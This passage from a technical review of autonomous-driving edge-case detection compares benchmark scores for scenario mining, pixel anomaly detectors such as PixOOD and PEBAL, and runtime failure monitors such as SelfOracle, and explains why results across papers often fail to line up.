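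Two further scores use balanced accuracy, one for moments in time and the other for whole recordings. Balanced accuracy is the mean of recall and the share of negatives correctly left unmarked, so a tool that marks everything scores 50% on both. Marking all the labelled road users without reading the query gives a HOTA-Temporal of 13.3%.

The table shows selected results from the 2025 and 2026 competitions. RefProg is the organisers' baseline, in which a language model writes a program from the 28 functions for each query.

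| | HOTA-Temporal | HOTA-Track | Balanced accuracy, moments | Balanced accuracy, recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2025: Zeekr_UMCV (first)** | 53.4% | 51.1% | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| **2025: RefProg** | 50.2% | 51.1% | 74.0% | 68.3% |
| **2026: HYU_OASIS (first)** | 38.5% | 52.6% | 74.3% | 77.1% |
| **2026: Argonaut (second)** | 37.0% | 55.1% | 75.5% | 80.8% |
| **2026: AutoMine (third)** | 36.4% | 49.3% | 77.2% | 76.3% |
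| **2026: RefProg** | 26.3% | 36.2% | 68.1% | 70.5% |

The test changed in 2026, so the lower HOTA-Temporal scores that year don't mean that the tools got worse. According to their code page for *RefAV*, the organisers increased the number of visual events from 120 to 600 and gave every description both matching and non-matching recordings.

An engineer collecting clips needs the right recordings more than exact positions, so Argonaut's 80.8% may matter more than its second place. HOTA-Temporal scores also depend heavily on the software that tracks road users. In Davidson and colleagues' tests, RefProg scored 64.8% with the labelled tracks and at most 50.1% with automatic ones.

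RefProg has an advantage on RefAV because it uses the same kind of functions that generated most of the benchmark's labels. Davidson and colleagues therefore also tested it on nuPrompt, a dataset with different labels, where it beat methods trained on that dataset. This shows that the functions are useful elsewhere, but not how large RefProg's advantage on RefAV is.

The scores are also generous because the evaluation, as Cao and colleagues explain, tries ten confidence thresholds for each query and keeps the one with the best HOTA result, which requires knowing the correct answers. It then uses the same threshold to calculate balanced accuracy for moments.

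Matches are also far more common in the benchmark than in a fleet's log. If AutoMine detected 77% of matching moments and correctly rejected 77% of the rest, and one moment in 10,000 matched, only about one alarm in 3,000 would be correct.

AutoMine has a language model write the search program, runs it on real recordings and revises it when the results look wrong, for example when it finds nothing. A second model checks the camera images for details that tracks don't contain, such as traffic lights and road surfaces. *Claude Code-Driving Scenario Mining for the Argoverse 2 Challenge* (Deng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses an image-reading model only as a final filter, discarding results when the model doesn't detect the described event. This can remove false alarms but can't recover missed cases. The method's HOTA-Temporal score was 27.9%, slightly above RefProg's.

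NVIDIA's 2026 *AV Causal Scenario Retrieval Challenge* has tools rank more than 600 videos for each of about 2,000 queries. Its main score is R-Precision, the share of matches among the first *R* results, where *R* is the number of videos that match the query. For example, if four videos match and two of them are in the first four places, R-Precision is 50%. The challenge also reports recall at ten, which can't exceed 50% for a query with 20 matching videos. Neither score can be calculated for an unlabelled log, because both require the total number of matches.

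### An industrial example: Meteor

Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and self-driving technology, presented a search tool called Meteor in May 2026. In *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), Mobileye claims that Meteor operates across millions of hours of driving data. According to Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's *Driving The Long Tail* (2026), a vision-language model first writes about 120 words describing each clip and scores it for rarity, visibility and complexity.

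Meteor then proposes an explanation for an error made by the current driving model, for example that the model performs poorly on pedestrians whose legs or head are hidden. It searches the log for similar clips, using queries such as "feet hidden by car hood". If the driving model's error on these clips is significantly higher than its average, Meteor accepts the explanation and uses the clips for training.

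This test is stronger than asking whether a clip looks unusual, because it checks whether the situation causes trouble for the driving model, but it covers only the clips that Meteor retrieved. Neither of the two articles reports how many types of failure the search misses, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua count an error as reproducible only if it belongs to a scenario that Meteor can name. The number of explanations tested also matters, because at the usual 5% significance level, about 50 out of 1,000 wrong explanations would pass by chance.

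Meteor's index could support a recall estimate through a stratified audit. The rarity scores would divide the clips into groups, and people would check random clips from each group, including clips rated as ordinary.

### Language models as detectors and graders

Some benchmarks ask a model to explain what is unusual in a scene. *Automated Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models on Self-driving Corner Cases* (2024) introduces CODA-LM, which adds written descriptions to images from CODA. According to *RAC3* (2024), CODA-LM contains 9,768 images, 500 of them in the test set, and covers general perception, perception of particular regions and driving suggestions. The CODA-LM paper automates the grading because correct free-text answers can be worded in many ways.

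A grader's verdicts need checking against human ones. *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (Manalu, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) does this for DashBench, a set of 1,709 dashcam clips in 88 categories. The grader decides whether a model's answer and a reference description match on the event, its cause, the road users and the timing. The paper uses Cohen's kappa to measure how well three graders agreed with people on samples of 100 answers. The last column shows what each kappa would mean if both the grader and the person accepted 35% of the answers.

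| Grader | Average kappa | Disagreements per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekV3 | 0.96 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.85 | 7 |
| Several models combined | 0.54 | 21 |

This agreement is high enough for DeepSeekV3 to be a practical replacement for human graders on this task. But it compares only text, without access to the video, so it can't detect errors in the reference description. OpenAI's o3 drafted these descriptions from three frames and the category name, and three people corrected each one.

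Of the 25 models tested, GPT-5, released in 2025, had the best result. When asked whether a clip showed an unusual or dangerous event, it answered yes for 97.83% of the clips, but its explanation was correct for only 46.52%. In many of the other cases, it presumably answered yes for the wrong reason or guessed.

The 97.83% is a recall, and it has the opposite weakness to the precision in *nuReasoning*. Every clip in DashBench contains an edge case or something close to one, so the result can't reflect false alarms on ordinary driving, and a model that flagged every clip would score 100%. The researchers also kept only clips where the event was clearly identifiable from 16 frames, which leaves out some of the cases a detector would be most likely to miss.

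The wording of the question also affected the results. When Manalu and colleagues asked GPT-5 only to describe the frames in detail, its description included the unusual event in 31.19% of the clips. Some tools, such as Meteor, index a log by its descriptions, so a text search for an event may not find the clip if the description leaves that event out.

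## Why do results from different studies not line up?

Developers choosing a detector have to compare results from many papers, because no single study tests all the candidates. But the same detector can score very well in one paper and very badly in another. The difference may come from which part of the image is scored, the roads in the test images, the training data or the evaluation software.

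### Scoring only the road or the whole image

PixOOD divides an image into small patches and compares each with typical examples of the 19 Cityscapes classes. A patch that doesn't match any class well gets a high anomaly score. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* evaluates two compact versions on LostAndFound, one built on DINOv2 and one on its successor, DINOv3. The usual evaluation counts only the road and the obstacles on it, while another removes the void label and counts everything else as normal.

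| Version | AP, road only | FPR95, road only | AP, whole image | FPR95, whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 87.46% | 1.81% | 0.20% | 70.49% |
| DINOv3 | 78.86% | 14.61% | 0.31% | 62.11% |

Random guessing would have an AP of about 0.8% on the road and 0.12% on the whole image. The DINOv2 version's AP is therefore more than a hundred times the guessing level on the road, but less than twice that level on the whole image. The ranking of the two versions also reverses between the road and the whole image.

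The obstacle pixels are the same in both evaluations, so the threshold that finds 95% of them is the same too. At that threshold, the DINOv2 version flags 1.81% of the road. Road makes up 15.31% of all pixels and the unlabelled surroundings 84.57%, according to Chan and colleagues. For the total to reach 70.49%, the detector must flag most of the surroundings:

(70.49% × 99.88 − 1.81% × 15.31) / 84.57 = 83%

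*Towards Real-Time PixOOD* justifies its whole-image evaluation by stating that LostAndFound has complete labels, unlike Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan. But Chan and colleagues write that LostAndFound has labels only for the obstacles and the road surface, which by their count make up 15% of the pixels. Labels cover 81% of the pixels in the Fishyscapes version of LostAndFound and 96% in RoadAnomaly21, so either would have suited a whole-image test better.

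Removing the void label therefore makes unlabelled areas count as normal, whatever they show, so flagging a pallet next to the road is a false alarm. Such objects could greatly lower average precision (AP). If they covered 1% of the image and outscored every obstacle on the road, an otherwise perfect detector would have an AP of about 6%. But they can't account for an AP of 0.20%, or for alarms on 83% of the surroundings, most of which must be ordinary buildings, trees and sky. The detector probably does fail outside the road, though 0.20% is not a reliable measure of how badly.

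Chan and colleagues provide a comparison with better labels. They ran the same methods on LostAndFound-NoKnown, where only the road is scored, and on 100 images from Fishyscapes LostAndFound, where most of the image is scored. Both sets come from the same recordings but contain different selections of images.

| Method | AP, road only | AP, most of the image |
|---|---|---|
| SynBoost | 81.8% | 64.9% |
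| Maximized entropy | 77.9% | 44.3% |
| Learned embedding density | 61.7% | 8.9% |
| Image resynthesis | 57.1% | 5.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.0% | 32.9% |
| Void classifier | 4.4% | 11.7% |
| Random guessing | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Most scores fall, but by very different amounts, and the void classifier's rises, so no conversion factor could turn one column into the other. Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a pixel's features are from those of the known classes, is slightly worse than image resynthesis on the road but more than six times as good on most of the image.

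Even the published scores for PixOOD are hard to reconcile. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) lists an AP of 93.55% and an FPR95 of 0.54% for it on Fishyscapes LostAndFound. If those figures include the area around the road, the original PixOOD is far better there than the compact version. The same paper lists an AP of 96.39% for PixOOD on the older RoadAnomaly set but 68.88% on RoadAnomaly21, while the detectors RbA, UNO and MultiShiftSeg all score higher on RoadAnomaly21. Scoring only the road in some of these tests would explain PixOOD's pattern, and so would using results from different versions of the detector. The paper doesn't state which region was scored.

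Studies can also treat individual objects differently. Mu and colleagues' detector, LARAD, is meant to find objects in implausible places, and they show two failures in which it flags a carriage and distant mountains. In RoadAnomaly21, the mountains would be void and the carriage could be a correct detection. *Segment Me If You Can*, by Chan, Lis and colleagues, gives an example in which a carriage and its horses are the anomaly, while parasols and a chair in the background are void.

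### Unfamiliar roads

PEBAL retrains a segmentation network on street scenes with COCO objects pasted in, so that the network learns not to assign unfamiliar objects to known classes. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) lists PEBAL's results on several validation sets. The table adds test results from Mu and colleagues and from Shoeb and colleagues.

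| Dataset | PEBAL's AP | PEBAL's FPR95 | AP of random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static, validation | 92.08% | 1.52% | about 2.4% |
| Fishyscapes LostAndFound, validation | 58.81% | 4.76% | 0.3% |
| RoadAnomaly21, test | 49.10% | 40.80% | 14.4% |
| RoadObstacle21, test | 4.98% | 12.68% | 0.3% |

Fishyscapes Static closely resembles PEBAL's training data, because both consist of Cityscapes streets with pasted objects. Fishyscapes LostAndFound has similar streets but real objects, and PEBAL's AP is 33 points lower there. Part of that drop comes from the smaller share of abnormal pixels. The further drop to 4.98% on RoadObstacle21 can't come from abnormal pixels being rarer, since random guessing scores about 0.3% on both LostAndFound and RoadObstacle21. RoadObstacle21 should be easier in one respect, because its evaluation covers only the road.

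The most likely cause is domain shift, meaning that the training and test images differ in ways unrelated to the unknown objects. Cityscapes shows German and nearby cities in ordinary conditions, while RoadObstacle21 includes gravel, brick, snow and darkness. A detector trained on Cityscapes may give a gravel road as high an anomaly score as the obstacle on it.

Learned embedding density is especially vulnerable to domain shift because it flags any image features that are improbable given the training data. Its AP is 61.70% on LostAndFound-NoKnown, which has the same lighting, camera settings and region as Cityscapes, but only 0.82% on RoadObstacle21. Its FPR95 rises from 10.36% to 46.38%. Since FPR95 doesn't depend on how rare the obstacles are, this rise shows that the detector separates obstacles from road less well on RoadObstacle21. Chan and colleagues also attribute the poor result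 to domain shift, pointing to the variety of road surfaces.

Domain shift affects methods differently. Between the same two datasets, SynBoost's AP falls from 81.8% to 70.3%, but maximized entropy's rises from 77.9% to 85.1%, so LostAndFound isn't easier for every method.

A low score on RoadObstacle21 can also be due more to training on Cityscapes than to the detection method. A company whose training recordings include gravel and snow might get much better results with the same method. ISSU's in-domain and cross-domain tests separate these two effects, which a single RoadObstacle21 score can't do.

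### Training data, networks and resolution

In the DINOv2 experiment that showed the large effect of outlier exposure, Shoeb and colleagues also tested MaxLogit on the same network. Softmax entropy and maximized entropy in the table both measure the network's uncertainty about a pixel's class, but only maximized entropy uses outlier exposure.

| Method | AP, RoadObstacle21 | FPR95, RoadObstacle21 | AP, LostAndFound-NoKnown | FPR95, LostAndFound-NoKnown |
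|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit | 42.73% | 4.26% | 60.19% | 12.88% |
| Softmax entropy | 42.73% | 4.27% | 36.87% | 14.86% |
| Maximized entropy | 81.51% | 0.99% | 85.42% | 1.15% |

On LostAndFound-NoKnown, maximized entropy is 49 points better than softmax entropy but only 25 points better than MaxLogit. The comparison with softmax entropy better isolates the effect of outlier exposure, because both methods use the same formula for the anomaly score. But the comparison with MaxLogit, the best alternative, is more useful to a developer deciding whether to use outlier exposure.

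Two methods have the same reported AP on RoadObstacle21, 42.73%, but one of these values may be a copying error. The methods' mean F1 scores are 21.89% and 15.04%, so they must rank the pixels differently, and equal AP values would be a remarkable coincidence.

The gain from outlier exposure varies by detector, so readers can't compare detectors fairly by subtracting a fixed number of points. In the DINOv2 experiment, outlier exposure raises AP on RoadObstacle21 by 39 points for softmax entropy but only 7 points for RbA, from 87.85% to 95.12%. RbA has less room to improve because it already does well without outlier exposure.

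The effect of the network is harder to isolate. Maximized entropy has an AP of 85.07% on RoadObstacle21 in its benchmark entry and 81.51% with DINOv2. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, the DINOv2 version scores higher, at 85.42% compared with 77.90% for the benchmark entry. These results don't show whether DINOv2 is the better choice, because the benchmark entry also uses meta-classification, a later step that removes false alarms, and the DINOv2 experiment doesn't.

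Training data can matter more than the parts of a detector that its developers consider new. Mu and colleagues trained LARAD on three artificial datasets. COCO-Mix contains pasted COCO objects, and KITTI-AR adds more realistic obstacles. For the third, Logic-6K, the researchers moved objects that already appear in Cityscapes scenes onto the road, so that only their position is unusual. On the older RoadAnomaly set, LARAD's AP was:

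- 89.38% with COCO-Mix only
- 92.08% with COCO-Mix and KITTI-AR
- 94.13% with all three

When the researchers kept the data and removed or replaced one part of the network at a time, AP fell by 0.8 to 2.7 points. The additional data therefore contributed more than any one of these parts. With COCO-Mix alone, LARAD would also rank below MultiShiftSeg (90.17%) and UEM (92.86%), both of which it beats with all three datasets.

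Resolution can also change a ranking. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* uses OSDaR-AR, a set of 1,800 railway images with artificial obstacles, to test two versions trained on railway scenes. The DINOv3 version has an AP of 56.75% and the DINOv2 version 43.62% when images are 1,792 pixels wide. At 640 pixels, the DINOv3 version drops to 10.60%, while the DINOv2 version drops only to 39.51%. The paper attributes the DINOv3 version's drop to larger patches, which leave less detail for small obstacles. But DINOv3's patches are 16 pixels wide and DINOv2's are 14, so patch size alone seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

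Papers try to label these differences. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) sorts methods by whether they use outlier exposure and whether they retrain the segmentation network. Yan and Elger also mark methods that train an additional network. But the labels don't always agree. Chan and colleagues list SynBoost as requiring data on unknown objects, while Shoeb and colleagues and Yan and Elger list it as working without outlier exposure.

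These categories also leave out pretraining. *OoDDINO* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) combines an existing anomaly detector with GroundingDINO, a network pretrained to match objects in images with text. GroundingDINO draws boxes around suspicious objects, and the system then uses different thresholds inside and outside the boxes. Its score is for the whole combination, so comparing it with a small network trained only on Cityscapes doesn't show which detection idea is better.

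### Two scores for the same detector

Chan and colleagues report a mean F1 of 54.2% for maximized entropy on RoadObstacle21, while Shoeb and colleagues report 48.51% in their survey. AP, FPR95, mean sIoU and mean PPV all match to within rounding, so the detector's output seems to be the same in both. Other methods show the same pattern.

| Method | Mean sIoU, both sources | Mean PPV, both sources | Mean F1, Chan and colleagues | Mean F1, Shoeb and colleagues |
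|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximized entropy | 47.9% | 62.6% | 54.2% | 48.51% |
| SynBoost | 44.3% | 41.8% | 40.4% | 37.57% |
| Image resynthesis | 16.6% | 20.5% | 9.5% | 8.38% |
| Learned embedding density | 35.6% | 2.9% | 2.4% | 2.31% |

The F1 calculation must therefore have changed. Chan and colleagues' published counts give maximized entropy an F1 of 63.7% at an overlap limit of 0.25, 55.7% at 0.50 and 40.1% at 0.75. A stricter limit can only lower F1, so the four limits between 0.25 and 0.50 must each give at least 55.7%, and the four between 0.50 and 0.75 at least 40.1%. The lowest possible mean over all eleven limits is:

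(63.7 + 5 × 55.7 + 5 × 40.1) / 11 = 49.3%

The survey's 48.51% is below this minimum, so it must come from a different way of counting hits or false alarms, or from averaging over different limits. Neither paper explains the change, and the survey describes the same formula without stating its limits.

A difference of almost six points is enough to change how methods rank. In the survey, PixOOD, DenseHybrid and RbA without outlier exposure all have a mean F1 between 50% and 51%, which is higher than the survey's score for maximized entropy. They would rank below maximized entropy if a reader took its score from the 2021 paper instead.

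Differences also arise when researchers copy results from earlier papers. Mu and colleagues list an AP of 91.80% for RbA on RoadObstacle21, while the survey lists 95.12%, the highest in its table. For Mask2Anomaly on Fishyscapes LostAndFound, Mu and colleagues list 46.04%, while Yan and Elger list 69.41%. Yan and Elger's figure comes from the 100 public validation images. Mu and colleagues' figure may come from the hidden test images, but they don't specify which.

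Validation and test results can differ widely, so a validation score may not show how a method would rank on the test images. On RoadObstacle21, maximized entropy has an AP of 94.14% on the 30 validation images and 85.07% on the 327 test images. Maximum softmax, the simplest method in Chan and colleagues' comparison, drops from 43.4% to 15.7%. Yan and Elger's own detector has an AP of 93.15% on the validation images, which would be fifth in the survey's table of test results. Maximized entropy has a higher validation score than that detector but ranks twelfth on the test images.

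Yan and Elger extended the Maskomaly detector and also reran the original. On the older RoadAnomaly set, they measured an AP of 73.19% for Maskomaly and 75.28% for their extension. Mu and colleagues list Maskomaly at 80.80%, its published result with optimised settings. The extension therefore scores higher than the rerun but lower than the published result. The rerun is the fairer comparison if both detectors used the same settings, because then only the extension differs.

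Studies that name the same dataset can also use different images from it. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* reports 87.46% on all 1,203 LostAndFound test images, while the survey's 85.07% for the larger, original PixOOD is on the smaller LostAndFound-NoKnown. The paper nevertheless describes the two results as consistent and concludes that its smaller network is just as accurate. Similarly, Chan and colleagues left 85 night and extreme-weather images out of their RoadObstacle21 experiments, and *OoDIS* uses exactly 85 more images than they did.

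### When the best scores are nearly equal

Mu and colleagues' comparison, from 2026, includes these test results from SegmentMeIfYouCan:

| Detector | AP, RoadAnomaly21 | FPR95, RoadAnomaly21 | AP, RoadObstacle21 | FPR95, RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LARAD | 96.59% | 2.51% | 90.61% | 0.07% |
| UNO | 96.33% | 1.98% | 93.20% | 0.20% |
| UEM | 95.58% | 4.70% | 94.38% | 0.10% |
| MultiShiftSeg | 91.92% | 4.90% | 95.29% | 0.07% |
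| OoDDINO | 85.60% | 7.70% | 94.50% | 0.05% |

SAFe's AP of 95.5% on RoadObstacle21 is practically the same as MultiShiftSeg's.

LARAD leads UNO by 0.26 points of AP on RoadAnomaly21, but a single object could reverse that difference. Anomalies cover 13.83% of the pixels in the 100 images, and the largest cover about 40% of an image. If all images are the same size, one such object contains 40 / (100 × 13.83), or 2.9%, of all the anomalous pixels. A detector that ranked that object's pixels last would lose about 2.5 points of AP, almost ten times LARAD's lead.

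The imbalance is even greater on RoadObstacle21. Obstacles make up 0.12% of the pixels in its 327 images of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, which is roughly 814,000 pixels. The largest obstacle covers 77,435 of them, almost a tenth. The five best AP values in Shoeb and colleagues' survey range from 92.87% to 95.12%, so how well each detector outlines this one obstacle could determine their order.

Differences in FPR95 are similarly hard to interpret when the values are this low. In the two-million-pixel image from earlier sections, the gap between 0.05% and 0.07% is about 156 road pixels. If the 2,400 obstacle pixels in that image formed a square, a one-pixel border around it would contain 200 pixels. A slightly generous outline by the annotator or the detector could therefore account for the whole gap.

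Pixel scores on RoadObstacle21 can still identify a poor detector but hardly distinguish the best ones. Shoeb and colleagues call the present benchmarks saturated, which is fair for these scores but less true of component scores. In the survey, RbA has the best AP on RoadObstacle21 but a mean F1 of only 57.44%, and the best mean F1 of any detector is 78.40%. The leading detectors' scores also vary considerably between datasets. In Mu and colleagues' comparison, LARAD has the best AP on RoadAnomaly21 but comes seventh of nine on RoadObstacle21.

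For these reasons, a lead of less than one point on a single dataset is not a good basis for choosing a detector, even before allowing for sampling error. A consistent lead on several datasets would be more convincing, especially if one research team ran all the detectors with the same software.

### What a comparable study has to report

Most of the contradictions above would be easy to resolve if every paper gave the following details:

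- the version of the dataset, the number of images and whether they are validation or test images
- the region that counts, the treatment of void pixels and the AP of random guessing
- all training data, including outlier exposure and pretraining, and whether training changed the original segmentation network
- the network and the input resolution
- the evaluation software and its version, the method of combining images, the threshold and any size filter
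- the source of each competing score, and the settings if the researchers ran the detector themselves

Running one simple method, such as MaxLogit, on the same network would also help. If MaxLogit already has an AP of 80% and the new detector has 85%, most of the new detector's score is due to the network. The software for SegmentMeIfYouCan's metrics is public and works with other datasets, so researchers don't need to write their own version of F1.

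Some differences between studies are deliberate. SegmentMeIfYouCan lets participants choose any network and almost any training data, which makes sense if the aim is to find the best complete system, as it might be for a company. Researchers who want to find the best detection idea and build on it need to compare ideas using the same network and training data.

Detectors also do different jobs, some on the vehicle and some on recorded data, and no single test could cover them all. Rahmani and colleagues point out that what counts as rare depends on the system's capabilities, the conditions it is designed for, regulations and safety goals. A benchmark with one fixed definition of an edge case would therefore suit some vehicles badly.

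PixOOD has two results on LostAndFound, one for the road only and one for the whole image, and which matters more depends on the use. A vehicle that has already located the road and needs warnings only about obstacles on it can ignore alarms on buildings, so the road-only score is the relevant one. An engineer searching recordings for unusual objects anywhere in the scene would have to look through those alarms, so the whole-image score matters more.

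However, the road-only score is realistic only if the vehicle can identify the road as accurately as the annotators did. According to Shoeb and colleagues, the road region often comes from another network in practice. If that network labels a crate at the edge of the road as sidewalk, the vehicle ignores the crate however high its anomaly score. A more realistic road-only test would use the road region that the vehicle's own software finds and count such a crate as missed. Researchers could report the result alongside the standard road-only score and a whole-image score, because all three can be computed from the same anomaly scores, as long as the labels cover the whole image.

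## Does a good detection score mean safer driving?

PixOOD scores very differently on the road alone and on the whole image, but neither result shows whether it would raise an alarm in time. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* measures the detector's speed on the Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for vehicles and robots. With the original scoring software, each image took 234.7 milliseconds, even though it was only 640 pixels wide. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers 6.5 metres in that time.

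Most of the delay came from one calculation that ran on the main processor instead of the graphics processor. Moving it to the graphics processor cut the processing time per image to 62.1 milliseconds, and compiling the whole program for the hardware cut it to 13.3 milliseconds, or 75 images a second. The car then travels less than 0.4 metres per image. The researchers had aimed for 25 images a second because they wanted an automated vehicle to react faster than a human driver.

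The compact detector's speed and its accuracy on LostAndFound were measured at different image widths. It processes 75 images a second when they are 640 pixels wide, but its average precision of 87.46% is for images 2,048 pixels wide. Shrinking those images to a width of 640 pixels would reduce an obstacle covering 100 pixels to about 10, a twentieth of the area of one of the patches that the network analyses. The speed measurement also excludes the time needed to load the image, decide what to do and apply the brakes.

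### Delay, distance and persistence

Three other quantities determine whether an alarm is useful on the road. Detection delay is the time between the hazard becoming visible and the alarm. Detection distance is how far away the hazard is when the alarm comes. Persistence is how long the alarm lasts, usually counted in consecutive images.

The distance a car needs is:

distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking)

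A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour needs about 62 metres to stop if it takes half a second to confirm the alarm and apply the brakes, then slows at 8 metres per second squared. It travels 14 metres during the half-second delay and 48 metres while braking. If the detector first flags a fallen crate at 55 metres, the car hits it at about 38 kilometres an hour. A benchmark that scores single photographs would still count the crate as found in every image taken from 55 metres or closer.

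A detector that raises false alarms on 0.1% of images would raise 90 an hour at 25 images a second and 270 an hour at 75.

A persistence rule can reduce this number by having the vehicle react only after, for example, three alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 11,000 hours. But a wet leaf that causes a false alarm in one image usually causes another in the next. If the 90 false alarms came in nine runs of ten consecutive images, the vehicle would still react to all nine runs.

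The rule also adds a delay. At 25 images a second, the third alarm comes 80 milliseconds after the first, and the car covers about 2 metres in that time. At PixOOD's original processing speed, the car would cover 13 metres between the first and third alarms.

How much warning a vehicle needs depends on how it responds. Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman give two examples in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*. At Level 4, where the vehicle drives without relying on a human, an alarm can trigger a "minimum risk manoeuvre", such as stopping safely. At Level 3, the vehicle can respond to an alarm by handing control back to the driver. A handover needs an earlier alarm because the driver may be looking at something else.

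### How early runtime monitors give warning

A runtime monitor is meant to predict failures in the driving software while it operates. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) presents SelfOracle, whose main version is a network trained to reconstruct camera images recorded during normal, sunny driving. A large reconstruction error suggests unfamiliar conditions. SelfOracle averages the error over several images to suppress brief alarms, and sets its alarm threshold using only data from normal driving.

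The researchers tested the detector with three driving networks on three simulated tracks, in darkness, rain, snow and fog. An alarm counted as correct only if it came in a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. They reserved those last four seconds for a response.

| Intended false alarm rate | Failures predicted | False alarms, normal conditions | False alarms, altered conditions |
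|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% |

The false alarm rates are per three-second window, and an hour contains 1,200 windows. The looser threshold would therefore produce about 55 false alarms an hour in normal conditions, and the stricter threshold would produce two or three. In the altered conditions, even the stricter threshold would produce about 60.

SelfOracle still gave useful predictions six seconds before a failure, but the paper advises caution because the artificial weather worsened gradually. The monitor may have detected fog rather than an approaching failure. The researchers also ran it on recordings, so its alarms could not prevent a crash.

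*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) compares several monitors on 265 simulated failures, some caused by bad weather and others by faulty driving networks in good weather. The monitors include SelfOracle, ensembles of driving networks, and ThirdEye, which uses heat maps of the parts of the image that influence the driving network.

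| Monitor | Recall, 1 s before failure | Recall, 2 s before | Recall, 3 s before | Precision, 3 s before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 94% | 79% | 64% | 53% |
| ThirdEye | 93% | 89% | 82% | 24% |
| Ensemble of 10 networks | 100% | 98% | 88% | 77% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 100% | 99% | 84% | 89% |

SelfOracle and the ensembles are only six points apart one second before failure, but at least 20 points apart three seconds before, when there is more time to react. According to the paper, three seconds is enough at 30 miles an hour, the speed of the simulated car. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared stops from that speed in 1.7 seconds, but needs 3.5 seconds from 100 kilometres an hour, so a three-second warning would be too short for a full stop at the higher speed.

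Looking further ahead can also produce more false alarms. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests a monitor that rejects actions likely to make the trip impossible to complete. When the monitor looked only one or two steps ahead, it responded too late. Looking six steps ahead raised the share of wrongly rejected actions from 1% to 11%, but at eight steps the share was 2%. Several of the reported averages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each setting was tested on six drives, too few to establish a trend.

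*RESCUE* (2026), a study of robot arms, shows that a monitor can have a good ranking score and still raise its alarms late. One monitor, which raised an alarm after a period without progress, had an AUROC of 0.979. Failed attempts tend to last longer, and correcting for the length of each attempt lowered the AUROC to 0.637. The monitor's alarms also came late relative to the last moment when the robot could still recover. Another monitor had a false-alarm rate of 26.5% in the test, although its threshold was chosen for 5%. Developers therefore have to measure ranking, false alarms and timing separately.

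### Which detected cases matter?

An early and correct alarm is of little use if the vehicle would have handled the situation anyway. Rahmani and colleagues argue that precision and recall don't show whether the detected situations are difficult for an automated vehicle. They want evaluations to connect each detection to the vehicle's behaviour, for example in a closed-loop simulation, where the vehicle's actions change what happens next. Expert ratings, such as those in Sonntag and colleagues' survey, cannot provide this connection.

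Rahmani and colleagues also propose ranking edge cases by exposure, severity and criticality. Criticality is how hard it is to prevent a failure, which depends partly on the time left to react and the vehicle's ability to recover.

By these criteria, moderate fog ranks low if the vehicle has several sensors that work well together. A sensor failure during an emergency manoeuvre ranks much higher. The survey recommends that vehicles detect safety-critical cases while driving and that developers include them in tests. Near misses deserve high priority in detection and logging, while cases that affect only comfort or availability need monitoring.

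Rahmani and colleagues don't give a formula for combining the factors, but an invented example shows why the ranking matters. Suppose that each year a fleet fails once in 1,000 encounters with situation A and five times in ten encounters with situation B, and that all the failures are equally serious. A detector that finds every instance of A and none of B has a recall of 1,000 / 1,010, or 99%, but it misses the situation in which five of the six failures occur.

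This ranking depends on how often the vehicle fails, so a developer would have to repeat it after major software updates. That takes work, but a detector's recall on a fixed list of unusual objects can't replace the ranking.

### ExceptionDrive: adding hazards to real scenes

*ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines what planners, the parts of driving software that choose the vehicle's path, do when a hazard appears. The researchers started with 850 scenes from nuScenes and 21 kinds of hazard or conflict, such as a pedestrian emerging from behind an obstacle or a collapsed road surface.

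A vision-language model (an AI model that processes images and text) selected suitable combinations of scene and hazard. An image editor then inserted the hazard, changing the rest of the scene as little as possible. Of the 3,446 combinations, 3,181 passed an automatic quality review. People checked 168 of these and accepted 163, or 97%. The Wilson interval for this rate (see the section on missed cases) is 93% to 99%, so the test set could contain roughly 40 to 215 faulty pairs if the sample is representative.

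The original driver's path may lead straight through an inserted hazard, so it can't serve as the correct answer. The benchmark instead marks a hazard region on the ground and checks the planned path against it. Two scores summarise the results:

- Unsafe Rate (UR) = scenes in which the planned path enters the hazard region / all scenes
- Hazard Clearance Compliance (HCC) = mean over all scenes of a score that is 0 if the path enters the region, and otherwise the smaller of 1 and (distance kept / distance required)

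For example, suppose a planner enters the region in two of four scenes, keeps half the required distance in the third, and keeps all of it in the fourth. Its UR is 50%, and its HCC is (0 + 0 + 0.5 + 1) / 4, or 37.5%.

The last column in the table is HCC divided by the share of scenes in which the path stayed out of the region. This is the average fraction of the required distance that the planner kept in those scenes.

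| Planner | UR | HCC | Required distance kept when outside the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 78.11% | 21.03% | 96% |
| Impromptu VLA | 78.92% | 19.64% | 93% |
| LightEMMA | 79.51% | 18.66% | 91% |
| VAD | 80.26% | 13.89% | 70% |
| AutoVLA | 81.93% | 10.37% | 57% |
| OmniDrive | 83.36% | 9.52% | 57% |
| DrivoR | 92.13% | 4.86% | 62% |

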